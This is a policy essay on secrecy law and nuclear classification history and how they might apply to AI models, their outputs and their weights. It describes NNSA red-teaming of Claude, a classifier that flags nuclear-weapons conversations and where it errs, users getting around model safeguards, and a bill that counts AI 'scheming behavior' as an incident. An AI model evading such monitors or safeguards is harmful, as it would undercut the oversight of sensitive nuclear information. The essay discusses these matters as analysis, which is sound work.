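Gross also tracked the use of new words from the titles of secret patents, such as "radar", in other patents and in the books that Google has scanned. Until 1945, use of these words grew no faster than use of new words from other patents. It then jumped, and the difference lasted until at least 1955. In books, words from applications that officials had reviewed and cleared showed no such jump. Gross takes this as evidence that the policy worked.

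This is good evidence that the subjects stayed out of print, but weaker evidence that the secrecy orders were the reason. Ordinary classification covered many of the same subjects and also loosened after the war, and radar would have become a famous word in any case. Word counts also cannot show what enemy scientists knew. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, quotes a 1946 report on wartime science. According to the report, the enemy had often discovered closely guarded American techniques independently, and in those cases secrecy "merely slowed down our own production".

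### Orders that last for decades

The longest orders in Gross's comparison of follow-on inventions lasted a little over five years, and most ended on a single date as the country returned to peace. The comparison shows that even short secrecy can push small firms out of a field for fifteen years, but it includes no inventions that stayed secret for thirty years. Gross warns that a longer policy might have had very different effects.

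De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied more recent secrecy orders, from the 1980s and 1990s. Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so they counted citations to the older patents that the secret inventions built on. They matched 505 of these older patents with 1,244 similar ones whose successors were published normally. Before the secrecy orders, the two groups had received the same number of citations.

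While an order of at least three years was in force, the first group attracted about 41 percent fewer new citations. The shortfall was 45 percent when counted up to five years after publication. A different statistical model gives 29 and 33 percent. Orders shorter than a year had no effect, as one would expect, because the Patent Office at that time did not publish patents until it granted them, which usually took longer than a year.

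Citations from companies without defence contracts fell by a larger proportion than those from defence contractors. This suggests that the decline was not only due to contractors continuing to invent but no longer patenting, to avoid secrecy orders. The effect was also concentrated among inventors more than 500 kilometres away, who were less likely to hear of an idea by other means.

For orders of six years or more, the shortfalls were 43 and 48 percent, only slightly larger than for the whole group. The proportional loss therefore seems to last as long as the order. But the study includes only orders that agencies eventually lifted, and none longer than 23 years. It also measures only activity around particular ideas, and some inventors who would otherwise have pursued those ideas may have done other work that was just as useful.

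Beyond that, we can only infer. Other people have probably reinvented much of what a secrecy order from the 1980s covers. In those cases, the order now protects little and deprives the public of little, and the remaining loss falls on the inventor. If nobody has reinvented what the order covers, it may still protect something valuable, but the public is still going without it.

### Spies and the Soviet atomic bomb

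The strongest case for nuclear secrecy comes from before the Manhattan Project, when physicists held back the graphite measurement that German scientists got wrong. They also withheld a paper by Louis Turner of Princeton on making plutonium in a reactor. Quist thinks the paper might have led German scientists to plutonium, a bomb material that was in some ways easier to obtain than highly enriched uranium. In both cases the authors imposed the secrecy themselves, for a few years, against an enemy already working on the problem.

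The Army's much stricter system failed to keep the bomb's design from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. At least two Americans at the laboratory also passed on information. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

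The historian David Holloway has estimated that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. If so, perfect secrecy at Los Alamos would have delayed the Soviet bomb by two or three years. That is a modest delay for such a large security system, though it might have mattered a great deal during the Korean War. A shortage of uranium, which spies could not supply, held up the Soviet programme in its early years.

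The basic science was even harder to keep secret. Within a few weeks in the spring of 1939, three groups in three countries independently measured how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases, a number that shows whether a chain reaction is possible. Quist notes that scientists in six countries began to study military uses of uranium between that spring and the end of 1940. He concludes that secrecy about a basic discovery usually delays other countries by only a few months when their scientists are working on the same question.

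### Hydrogen bombs in five countries

A modern hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to compress and ignite a separate stage of fusion fuel. The American physicists Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out this design in 1951. Four countries besides the United States had tested bombs of this type by 1968.

| Country | First atomic test | First full test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb | Interval |
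|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

The Soviet hydrogen bomb design does not seem to have come from Fuchs. He knew only an earlier American design that did not work, and Hans Bethe argued that it must have led the Russians to the same failure, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The working idea came from a series of accidents long after Fuchs had left Los Alamos. A later book claimed that another Los Alamos spy had passed on the secret. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reported that historians called the case sketchy but worth investigating.

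Some of the most useful information was public. In October 1945 the London *Times* reported a speech by the physicist Marcus Oliphant, who said it was now possible to build a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those dropped on Japan. Five days after the report appeared, the directors of the Soviet atomic project had the superbomb on their agenda, according to Physics Today (1996).

Tests also reveal information. The first Soviet thermonuclear device, exploded in August 1953, released almost half a megaton, about 20 times the energy of the Nagasaki bomb (Wellerstein and Geist 2017, *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*). According to the Nuclear Museum, an American panel under Bethe studied the radioactive debris and concluded that the device was not a "true" hydrogen bomb, because fusion had supplied no more than a fifth of the energy. Soviet scientists could in principle have studied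 American debris in the same way, although some later wrote that they had learned nothing useful from it.

Not all the later programmes were fully independent, since a British scientist reportedly gave the French a hint. But China went from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test in less than three years, without American help and after its break with the Soviet Union. Secrecy may still have slowed all four countries, since nobody can know how fast they would have gone with the American plans. It clearly did not stop a government that had physicists and an atomic bomb and strongly wanted a hydrogen bomb.

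The principle behind the hydrogen bomb has been public since *The Progressive* printed Morland's article in 1979, despite the government's attempt to block it in court. Since then, only India and North Korea have joined the countries that have announced a hydrogen bomb test. This suggests that not knowing the principle was not the main obstacle for most countries.

### Knowledge and bomb material

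A country also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a bomb, and these are much harder to get than a description of one. More than four fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made them. Los Alamos, which designed the weapons, received about 4 percent.

In an experiment that began in 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that experts thought would probably work. South Africa later built six simple uranium bombs without a confirmed nuclear test, once it could enrich its own uranium.

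Governments therefore try to control the material. International inspectors check that civilian uranium and plutonium stay in civilian use, and exporting countries restrict sales of reactors and enrichment equipment. India's 1974 test showed a failure of early controls rather than of secrecy, because its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

In enrichment, however, controlling information also helps control material, because the secret is how to make the material. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a company in the enrichment industry. Pakistan used them to produce uranium for bombs, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The stolen designs helped these countries with enrichment, which a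 general description of a bomb could not have done.

Like Albert Narath's review group, Quist thinks old nuclear technology still needs protection, and he singles out methods of producing highly enriched uranium. Iraq offers some support for this view. In the 1980s it tried to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation, a method the United States had used during the Second World War and largely declassified afterwards. Iraq had made only small amounts of enriched uranium when inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991. The published information had helped Iraq get started but had not given it the engineering skill to run the machines well.

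Secrecy is not the only reason that just nine countries have nuclear weapons. Sweden, Germany and Japan could have built them and chose not to, for reasons that included alliances, treaties and public opinion. The most defensible claim is that secrecy has probably slowed countries with little industry and few experts, mostly by withholding the engineering details of enrichment and weapons, but has done little to slow countries with strong laboratories of their own.

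### What secrecy cost science

According to Quist, who worked on classification, secrecy slows research because scientists repeat work that others have already done, miss ideas from neighbouring fields, and take longer to find errors because few people can check the results. Secret work also attracts fewer good people. The Atomic Energy Commission said in 1949 that many scientists avoided its projects because they expected to be unable to publish. A 1970 Defense Department report found that laboratories doing highly classified work were having more and more trouble recruiting the best scientists, though opposition to the Vietnam War may explain part of that.

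The Manhattan Project is the obvious counterexample, since it was both extremely secret and very fast. Quist attributes this to most of the world's leading experts being inside the project, so the information still reached the people who could best use it. Gross's results for contractors fit this explanation, because he detected no loss of citations to their secret inventions. Even so, Groves's limits on what each person could know delayed the work at least once, and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at an Oak Ridge uranium plant.

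Richard Tolman's committee, which drew up the first rules for releasing the Manhattan Project's science, thought there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years. But it warned that such control would weaken the country "disastrously" in the longer run, perhaps twenty years ahead. After a 1955 conference at which American and Soviet scientists exchanged information, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Eugene Wigner wrote that if one side published everything and the other did not, the open side would find it hard to stay ahead.

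Some of the loss cannot be counted, because citation data does not include papers that nobody wrote. Theodore Kenyon complained in 1957 that researchers could not find out which nuclear topics were still secret. That uncertainty gave them a good reason to choose another subject.

Government and industry spent about $5.2 billion on protecting classified information of all kinds in fiscal 2000. Only about 5 percent of the government's share went to managing classification, which includes deciding what should be secret. Quist suggests that spending more on those initial decisions might have reduced the total. Correcting them later takes time. When staff at Oak Ridge reviewed 342 old documents on uranium enrichment in the late 1980s, they spent about 17 minutes reading each one and another nine on paperwork if its status changed.

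### What the public did not know

Secrecy also kept people from learning about risks to their health. In December 1949 the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine, partly to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production from the air. Radioactive iodine settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. Families downwind could have stopped drinking local milk for a few weeks if they had known. The government did not disclose the release until 1986.

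Military reasons could explain some of the silence about Hanford, but not all nuclear secrecy had a military purpose. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official instructed staff to classify documents on experiments with human subjects if their release might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. A presidential committee drew attention to this instruction in the 1990s, after Hazel O'Leary began opening the department's files. An enemy would have gained no military advantage from those documents, but the people in the experiments could have used them to seek treatment or compensation.

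Quist thinks that unnecessary secrecy about fallout from weapons tests in the 1950s and 1960s probably did much to destroy the public's trust in the Commission. People then also distrusted information that was true and reassuring, because they could not check it.

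## What existing secrecy law already reaches in AI

Neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the Invention Secrecy Act mentions artificial intelligence. The Atomic Energy Act may still cover some of what AI models write, because it defines Restricted Data by subject, regardless of author. The Invention Secrecy Act reaches much less because it covers only patent applications.

*AI “Born Secret”?*, by the Princeton researchers Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, argues that if a chatbot tells a user how to build a nuclear bomb, the answer may be Restricted Data under the nuclear law, even if the model assembled it from public sources. It also argues that the developer may have broken the law by communicating the answer, and describes "a high chance" that the developer would be liable. That seems too confident, because the argument depends on several points that courts have never settled.

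### Whether an answer is Restricted Data

An answer that explains how to design a nuclear bomb falls under the Act's phrase "all data concerning" the design of atomic weapons. The developer would object that the model only combined published facts. When the government faced the same objection over Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article, it replied that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Warren then blocked publication. A model that draws on thousands of papers to answer one question does roughly what Morland did, so Zhang and Henderson use the case as their guide. But Warren granted only a preliminary injunction, and he never expressly adopted the born-secret reading.

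They also cite the Princeton student John Aristotle Phillips and write that the government classified his bomb paper, but the evidence for that is weak. The Livermore experiment of the 1960s supports their point better, since its young physicists reached a plausible bomb design using only public sources.

The Energy Department's 1998 rule on private work is a bigger obstacle to classifying chatbot answers, because it requires a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary, who could not review millions of answers individually. The Secretary could make one decision for a whole subject, as happened with the SILEX enrichment process in 2001. Until then, a model's answer would be secret under the born-secret reading of the Atomic Energy Act but unclassified under the department's own rule.

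### Who communicates it, and with what knowledge

The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who communicate, transmit or disclose Restricted Data. A model is not a legal person, so someone else has to be the offender. When a model runs on a company's servers, the company sends the answer to the user, which looks like transmission. But nobody at the company has read the answer, whereas the editors of *The Progressive* had read Morland's article. A court could also treat the model as a tool, like a calculator. The user would then have created the information, and nobody would have communicated it until the user passed it on.

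Prosecutors would also have to show that the developer had reason to believe the data would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson think Warren made this requirement easy to meet, because once he had found the article potentially harmful, he assumed the editors had such reason. They add that AI companies have publicly warned of such risks. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to the dangers it had predicted from AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

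A general warning is poor evidence for this offence, because under the Atomic Energy Act the offence depends on what the developer had reason to believe about particular data. In the 1979 case against The Progressive, officials had told the magazine's editors which passages worried them before the government sued. If general warnings were enough, a company that tested its models and published the results would be easier to convict than one that never tested them.

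The government could close this gap by sending a company a letter describing what its model had produced. The company could then no longer plead ignorance, and the Attorney General could seek an injunction against a release. Zhang and Henderson say the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, could also subpoena the developer. They think the Atomic Energy Act may already block the release of some very capable models, because users can often get around safeguards that developers add after training.

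In the Federation of American Scientists' account of the SILEX case, Andrew Weston-Dawkes, an Energy Department classification official, described "a long history of us going out to people" in the private sector whose work needed a classification review. He pointed to a 1972 notice in which the Atomic Energy Commission told anyone working on isotope separation to notify it once they had demonstrated a process. That notice would apply more easily to an AI system that worked out a new enrichment method than to a chatbot's answer, because a company would probably know that it had such a method.

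### Open and closed models

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can check each answer and block it. If the developer publishes the weights, as with an open model, anyone can run the model on their own computer and remove its safeguards, and the developer never sees the model's answers.

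Zhang and Henderson suggest that only the answers of a closed model might be Restricted Data. For an open model, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data if the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from them, or perhaps only the weights that hold the nuclear information. These would be difficult to separate because a model usually spreads what it has learned over many of its weights. The developer also cannot take the weights back once people have copied them.

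The argument works best for a model that has memorised a secret document. It is weaker for a model whose weights contain no bomb design but which is good enough at physics to work one out when asked. The Atomic Energy Commission believed that Restricted Data could arise in a private citizen's mind, but it meant the idea itself, not the ability to have it. If the ability counted, the weights of any sufficiently capable model would be secret, even if nobody had ever asked it about bombs. Zhang and Henderson do not settle when a secret comes into existence in a system that does research on its own.

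A court would also have to consider the First Amendment. Mark and Scher argue in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that it probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. But they also describe limits on releasing open models as a prior restraint imposed by officials, so the government could not assume that the weights are unprotected.

If Warren's second opinion were good law, weights that contained Restricted Data would stay secret even after a mistaken release. Everyone who shared a copy would be transmitting Restricted Data, though most would have no reason to believe that sharing it would do harm. If the government tried to enforce this, it would face the same problem it had with Charles Hansen's letter in 1979, when a newspaper not covered by the court orders printed the secret.

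### Testing models with the government

In practice the government has tested models in cooperation with their developers. According to *AI*, a Department of Energy web page on its national security work, the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) leads nuclear and radiological testing of the most advanced models.

AI companies have a practical reason to cooperate with the Energy Department, since they cannot test for secrets they do not know. OpenAI assessed its o1 model in December 2024 using expert conversations and 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering, among other tests. It concluded from unclassified information that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon, but added that a comprehensive test would need the Energy Department's help. If a company did draw a secret design out of its model, it would also have Restricted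 Data on an ordinary office computer.

The NNSA has tested AI models in a secure setting, beginning in April 2024 with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its staff "red-teamed" the model, meaning they tried to make it misbehave to find its weaknesses. Anthropic believed that nobody had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment before. Firstpost reported that Anthropic did not disclose what the tests found.

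After a year of this work, the two organisations built a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, and kept it at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's staff. The company could not show the agency its users' conversations, so it wrote artificial ones for the test, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

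These figures also imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, and the misses were 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts but 3.8 percent of all prompts. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a system that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless conversations would have a nearly even chance of making no mistakes on them.

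Real conversations have the opposite mix, since most people who ask about nuclear subjects want to know about energy, medicine or the news. If 10 of every 10,000 nuclear conversations were harmful, a classifier with a false alarm rate of 1 percent would flag about 100 harmless conversations for every nine or ten harmful ones. Anthropic found false alarms when it applied the classifier to a share of Claude's traffic. The classifier flagged conversations about events in the Middle East, which a second system that reviews several flagged conversations together identified as harmless. The classifier also caught test questions from Anthropic employees who did not know it was running.

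Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has a background in nuclear safety. She calls Anthropic's promise security theatre and argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection is strong against the danger that a model repeats a secret it has read, but a model might also work out one it has not read, as Morland and the Livermore physicists did. Her doubt about the test is harder to answer, because its most important results are classified and outsiders cannot check them.

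The classifier flags conversations that resemble the NNSA's list, but it does not determine whether an answer is Restricted Data. Only officials can remove information from that category. A company therefore still cannot find out exactly which answers the law forbids.

Either side can end the cooperation. In March, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that President Trump had told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safety, and that the Defense Secretary had designated the company a supply chain risk. A retired general quoted by PBS said Claude was by then in wide use across the government, including in classified settings. The dispute was not about nuclear secrets, but it threatened the arrangement for detecting nuclear secrets.

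The law is much clearer when the government runs a model on its own secrets. In August 2025 the NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's models were running on a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) and Amazon launched a cloud computing system for secret Restricted Data. If a laboratory trained a model on weapons data that could be recovered from the weights, officials would have little trouble treating the weights as Restricted Data, because the information would belong to the government and the people handling it would already have accepted its secrecy rules.

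### The ATOMIC Act

A bill in Congress would put the testing on a statutory footing. Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, on 27 July 2026. It would have the Energy Department's national laboratories test advanced models for nuclear risks, including whether users can get around their safeguards. Under Deseret News (2026)'s summary of the text, an "AI nuclear incident" would be any of the following:

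- an AI system generates information or help likely to serve someone who unlawfully develops, acquires or uses a nuclear weapon or nuclear material
- an AI system generates Restricted Data
- someone loses control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities
- a foreign terrorist organisation or adversary gains access to such a system or interferes with it
- an AI system shows "scheming behavior" relating to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles

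The entry on Restricted Data makes sense only if a model's output can be Restricted Data, as Zhang and Henderson argue. The bill has not passed, so it is no authority for that view, and the summary does not cover who would decide whether an output qualifies. Under the 1998 regulations, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would have to sign a decision before a private company's model could cause such an incident. In practice, officials could count these incidents only if they dropped that rule or treated it as irrelevant to the tests.

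The ATOMIC Act would cover developers that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Deseret News reports that developers could also qualify based on the computing power used in training. Covered companies would have to give the laboratories secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect their trade secrets. The department would report to Congress within a year and then annually, and the programme would end after seven years. Maloy's aide Andrew Caprio said the bill was "not putting guardrails" on AI and left that discussion for later.

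Caprio also argued that testing the largest developers would in effect cover smaller ones, because many smaller models are trained on the answers of bigger ones. He cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. But a model trained this way does not come with the larger company's filters, and its developer may publish the weights. The tests would therefore miss some models that nobody could recall once they were released.

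ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported just before the August recess that the bill had gone to the House Science, Space and Technology Committee. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action after the bill's introduction. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

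States have less room to act. In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made large developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties, including with nuclear weapons. The governor vetoed it the next month. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act might have overridden the nuclear part, because the federal government may have exclusive authority over nuclear information. But in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar punitive damages under state law for plutonium contamination. A state law that makes companies pay for harm therefore has a better chance of surviving a court challenge than one that restricts what their models may disclose.

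### Patents and AI

The Invention Secrecy Act applies to inventions disclosed in patent applications, and an AI company can often do without a patent. A patent would reveal the invention to competitors, and it would be hard to enforce against a rival that trains its models in private, since the owner could not easily see which methods the rival used. A trade secret needs no application and lasts as long as the company can keep it secret. Trade secrecy suits model weights particularly well, because customers can use a closed model without having its weights.

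Researchers who want credit can publish instead of seeking a patent, and companies that want patents often publish too. In 2017 Google applied for a patent on the transformer, the design behind most language models, and its researchers posted a paper describing it within weeks. The Patent Office's security review can take months, so a secrecy order could have come after the paper had been widely read.

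An order would also bind only the applicant and anyone who had learned of the invention from them. Another laboratory that found the same training method independently could use or publish it. That matters more in AI than it did for Conductron's radar tiles, because several companies work on the same problems at the same time.

Some secrecy orders may well cover AI. Defence contractors use AI in targeting, surveillance and electronic warfare, and agencies routinely seek orders on contractors' classified inventions. The Patent Office does not break down its figures on secrecy orders by technology, so outsiders cannot count those that cover AI. Searching patents issued after their secrecy orders were lifted would turn up few cases, because agencies now lift few orders.

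The Invention Secrecy Act may matter more for inventions made with AI than for AI systems themselves. If a company uses a model to design a better radar-absorbing coating and applies for a patent, examiners will screen the application like any other. The company must name a human inventor, because a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that an AI system cannot be one.

The Atomic Energy Act could apply to an AI company with a new way of enriching uranium even if the company never applied for a patent, because the Act requires people to report useful nuclear discoveries within six months. The Act does not settle whether a company has made a discovery if the method appears in its model's answer to a customer and nobody at the company has read it.

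## Proposals to classify or restrict AI research, measured against the precedents

Existing law covers only a small part of AI research, so people who want to keep the research secret, or to stop some of it, mostly propose new rules. Some want to keep rivals, above all China, from getting American AI. Others want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Both groups look to the 1940s for precedents, but the laws from that period are much better models for secrecy than for a ban.

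### Secrecy to keep AI from rivals

The best-known argument for government secrecy is "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would lead the effort to build AI that matches and then surpasses people. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The government would vet and constantly monitor them and limit their freedom to leave. He expected the arrangement to be closer to the Defense Department's contracts with Boeing than to outright nationalisation.

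His main reason is the risk of theft. He doubts that any private company could stop a determined Chinese effort to steal its model weights, so an American lead would be worth little without government security. He also thinks that elected governments, not chief executives, should control what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world.

He says little about how the secrecy would end. Companies would develop civilian uses "once the initial peril has passed", as they did with nuclear power. But companies got access to reactor technology only after Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, nine years after the war.

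Officials have also invoked the Manhattan Project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) quotes both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and thinks such analogies are steering policy off course. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) came out of a year's work on how to set up and secure a national project. Its central claim is that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory.

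In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) makes the narrower proposal that the United States should not let its laboratories push the frontier until they can resist hackers working for a state. In July the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI by taking over two employees' accounts. The proposed restriction would end when the laboratories met a security standard, though someone would still have to decide when they had.

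Government security would probably be better than a start-up's, but Klaus Fuchs still passed the plutonium bomb's design from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union then had to make plutonium before it could use the design, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only computers to run it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, asks which "hard step" in AI the United States could stop China from reproducing. Nobody has yet found one as hard as making bomb material, though making advanced chips comes closest.

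### Limits on research to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty by a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model, banning training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitoring those above 10^22. The group estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10^24 limit.

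These proposals also restrict research because better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability, by about two thirds a year on past trends. At that rate, a model that needs the banned amount of computing today would need a hundredth as much in a little over four years, and developers could train it without anyone's approval.

The treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computing it needs
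- methods for training models across scattered computers or for evading the treaty's limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted. An international technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments monitor and submit for review, and "prohibited" work, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish. Each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Inspectors could interview people who used to do restricted work, track where they work now and be stationed in high-risk organisations.

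Scher and colleagues cite the born-secret reading of the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for restricting a subject in advance. They list the Invention Secrecy Act among the laws that could help contain AI research in the United States. They have learned a useful lesson from the nuclear system, where outsiders complained for decades that nobody would tell them what was secret. Their proposed treaty would let researchers ask its technical body which research is restricted.

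The precedents offer weaker support for stopping AI research than for keeping it secret. The Atomic Energy Act limited who could know about nuclear weapons while the government kept building them, and the Invention Secrecy Act restricts disclosure. Scher and colleagues write that a secrecy order can also stop inventors from using their inventions, but under the mildest type the inventor can make and sell the product. A closer precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission's 1967 request that private companies stop their centrifuge research. The companies complied, but they had already accepted government controls by contract.

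A ban and a secrecy system would also conflict. To show that it had stopped the banned research, the United States would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres and Chinese officials interview its researchers. If the government had already moved those researchers to Aschenbrenner's secure site, China would have good reason to suspect that the work was continuing there.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 methods for checking compliance but leaves open which research to ban. He has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering for secret projects, and in automated checks of code and model activity for known companies. Companies could also be required to register research plans in advance and submit results for prepublication review.

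He cites both American laws as precedents for that review, but neither set up a general review of scientific papers. The closest American attempt was the 1981 cryptography review, which its designers made voluntary after rejecting compulsory controls.

Research that needs little computing capacity is the hardest to restrict. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world. He adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

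Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative. He also warns that governments could misuse the same tools to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American policy institute. They asked for the option of slowing research, which is a much smaller request than a treaty with no end date.

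### What the Constitution would allow

Mark and Scher examined licensing the release of AI models and classifying AI research, two policies Congress might adopt. Aaron Scher also worked on the treaty and the verification paper, so the three documents are not independent support for one another.

Licensing has better legal prospects than classification. Mark and Scher think courts would accept a licensing system that affects speech if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and put the burden of proof on the government. Enforcing classification would create a prior restraint, so the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, the test that Justice Stewart proposed in the Pentagon Papers case.

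In September 2025 they saw no demonstration of AI's destructive power comparable to what the government could show for the bomb. The weaknesses in encryption that AI companies reported in 2026 are more specific evidence of danger. That evidence could help justify keeping a particular attack secret, but would do little to justify classifying AI research in general.

Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. The Supreme Court expects clear authority from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance, and no agency has that authority over AI research. They consider the Defense Production Act, which presidents use to secure supplies for national defence, too risky a basis for restricting publication.

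They also worry that the process is too slow. By their count, approval just to collect information from companies can take 208 days, though the steps they list add up to 268. They therefore want Congress to exempt AI rules from public comment and from review by the White House's regulatory office. That would let the government respond faster, but it would also remove public comment, one of the few checks that worked on the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1967 the Commission published Part 26, a proposed rule on privately developed nuclear information, for comment. Lawyers attacked its legal basis, and the Commission never issued it.

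One paper calls the Atomic Energy Act a "ready precedent" for classifying AI research. Congress made a whole subject secret by law, including work at universities and companies, and relaxed the rules in 1954, which the paper takes to show that born secrets need not be permanent. This reading relies heavily on the Act's wording and on the one trial court that granted an injunction under it. The paper does not discuss the Justice Department's doubts in the 1960s about private research, or the 1998 rule that requires a written decision before private work becomes classified.

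The paper suggests that nuclear secrecy may have helped to keep bombs out of the hands of terrorists, though control of plutonium and enriched uranium explains this at least as well. It describes classification as "legally robust" in its conclusion but says earlier that it "rests on unsteady footing", and the more cautious judgment fits its analysis better.

### The export-control order of June 2026

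On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to close access to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A report in Russian by Antipov (2026), *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка*, cites the news agency AFP as saying that the government had never before used export controls to take a leading AI model out of service. Officials explained little about the order, and later let a limited group of American partners use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned to ordinary users on 1 July.

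John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, defended strict control at a conference in Washington. He compared the models' abilities to digital nuclear weapons and said rivals might steal them and use them against the United States.

This restriction ended far sooner than most secrecy orders do. One likely reason is that it took away a product people were already using, so the disruption was immediate and public. A secrecy order usually affects an inventor who cannot discuss the invention and has few customers to complain. The June order is a weaker precedent for restricting research, because it restricted the use of finished models and left researchers free to study and publish.

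The government also continued to control releases in other ways. OpenAI soon launched GPT-5.6 with very limited access and agreed to admit customers only after the government had checked each one. Antipov reports that critics call this licensing in practice. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that an executive order in June directed a group led by the National Security Agency to write a framework for giving the government access to new models up to 30 days before release.

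The White House discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but does not plan to publish its details, Semafor reported. Semafor's columnist thinks there is not yet much to hide. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, accepts that the most capable AI deserves some attention from security agencies, but objects that a narrow group is deciding who may use the models, on terms that others cannot see. People could at least tell when the June order had ended, whereas a private arrangement for checking every new model may never have a clear end.

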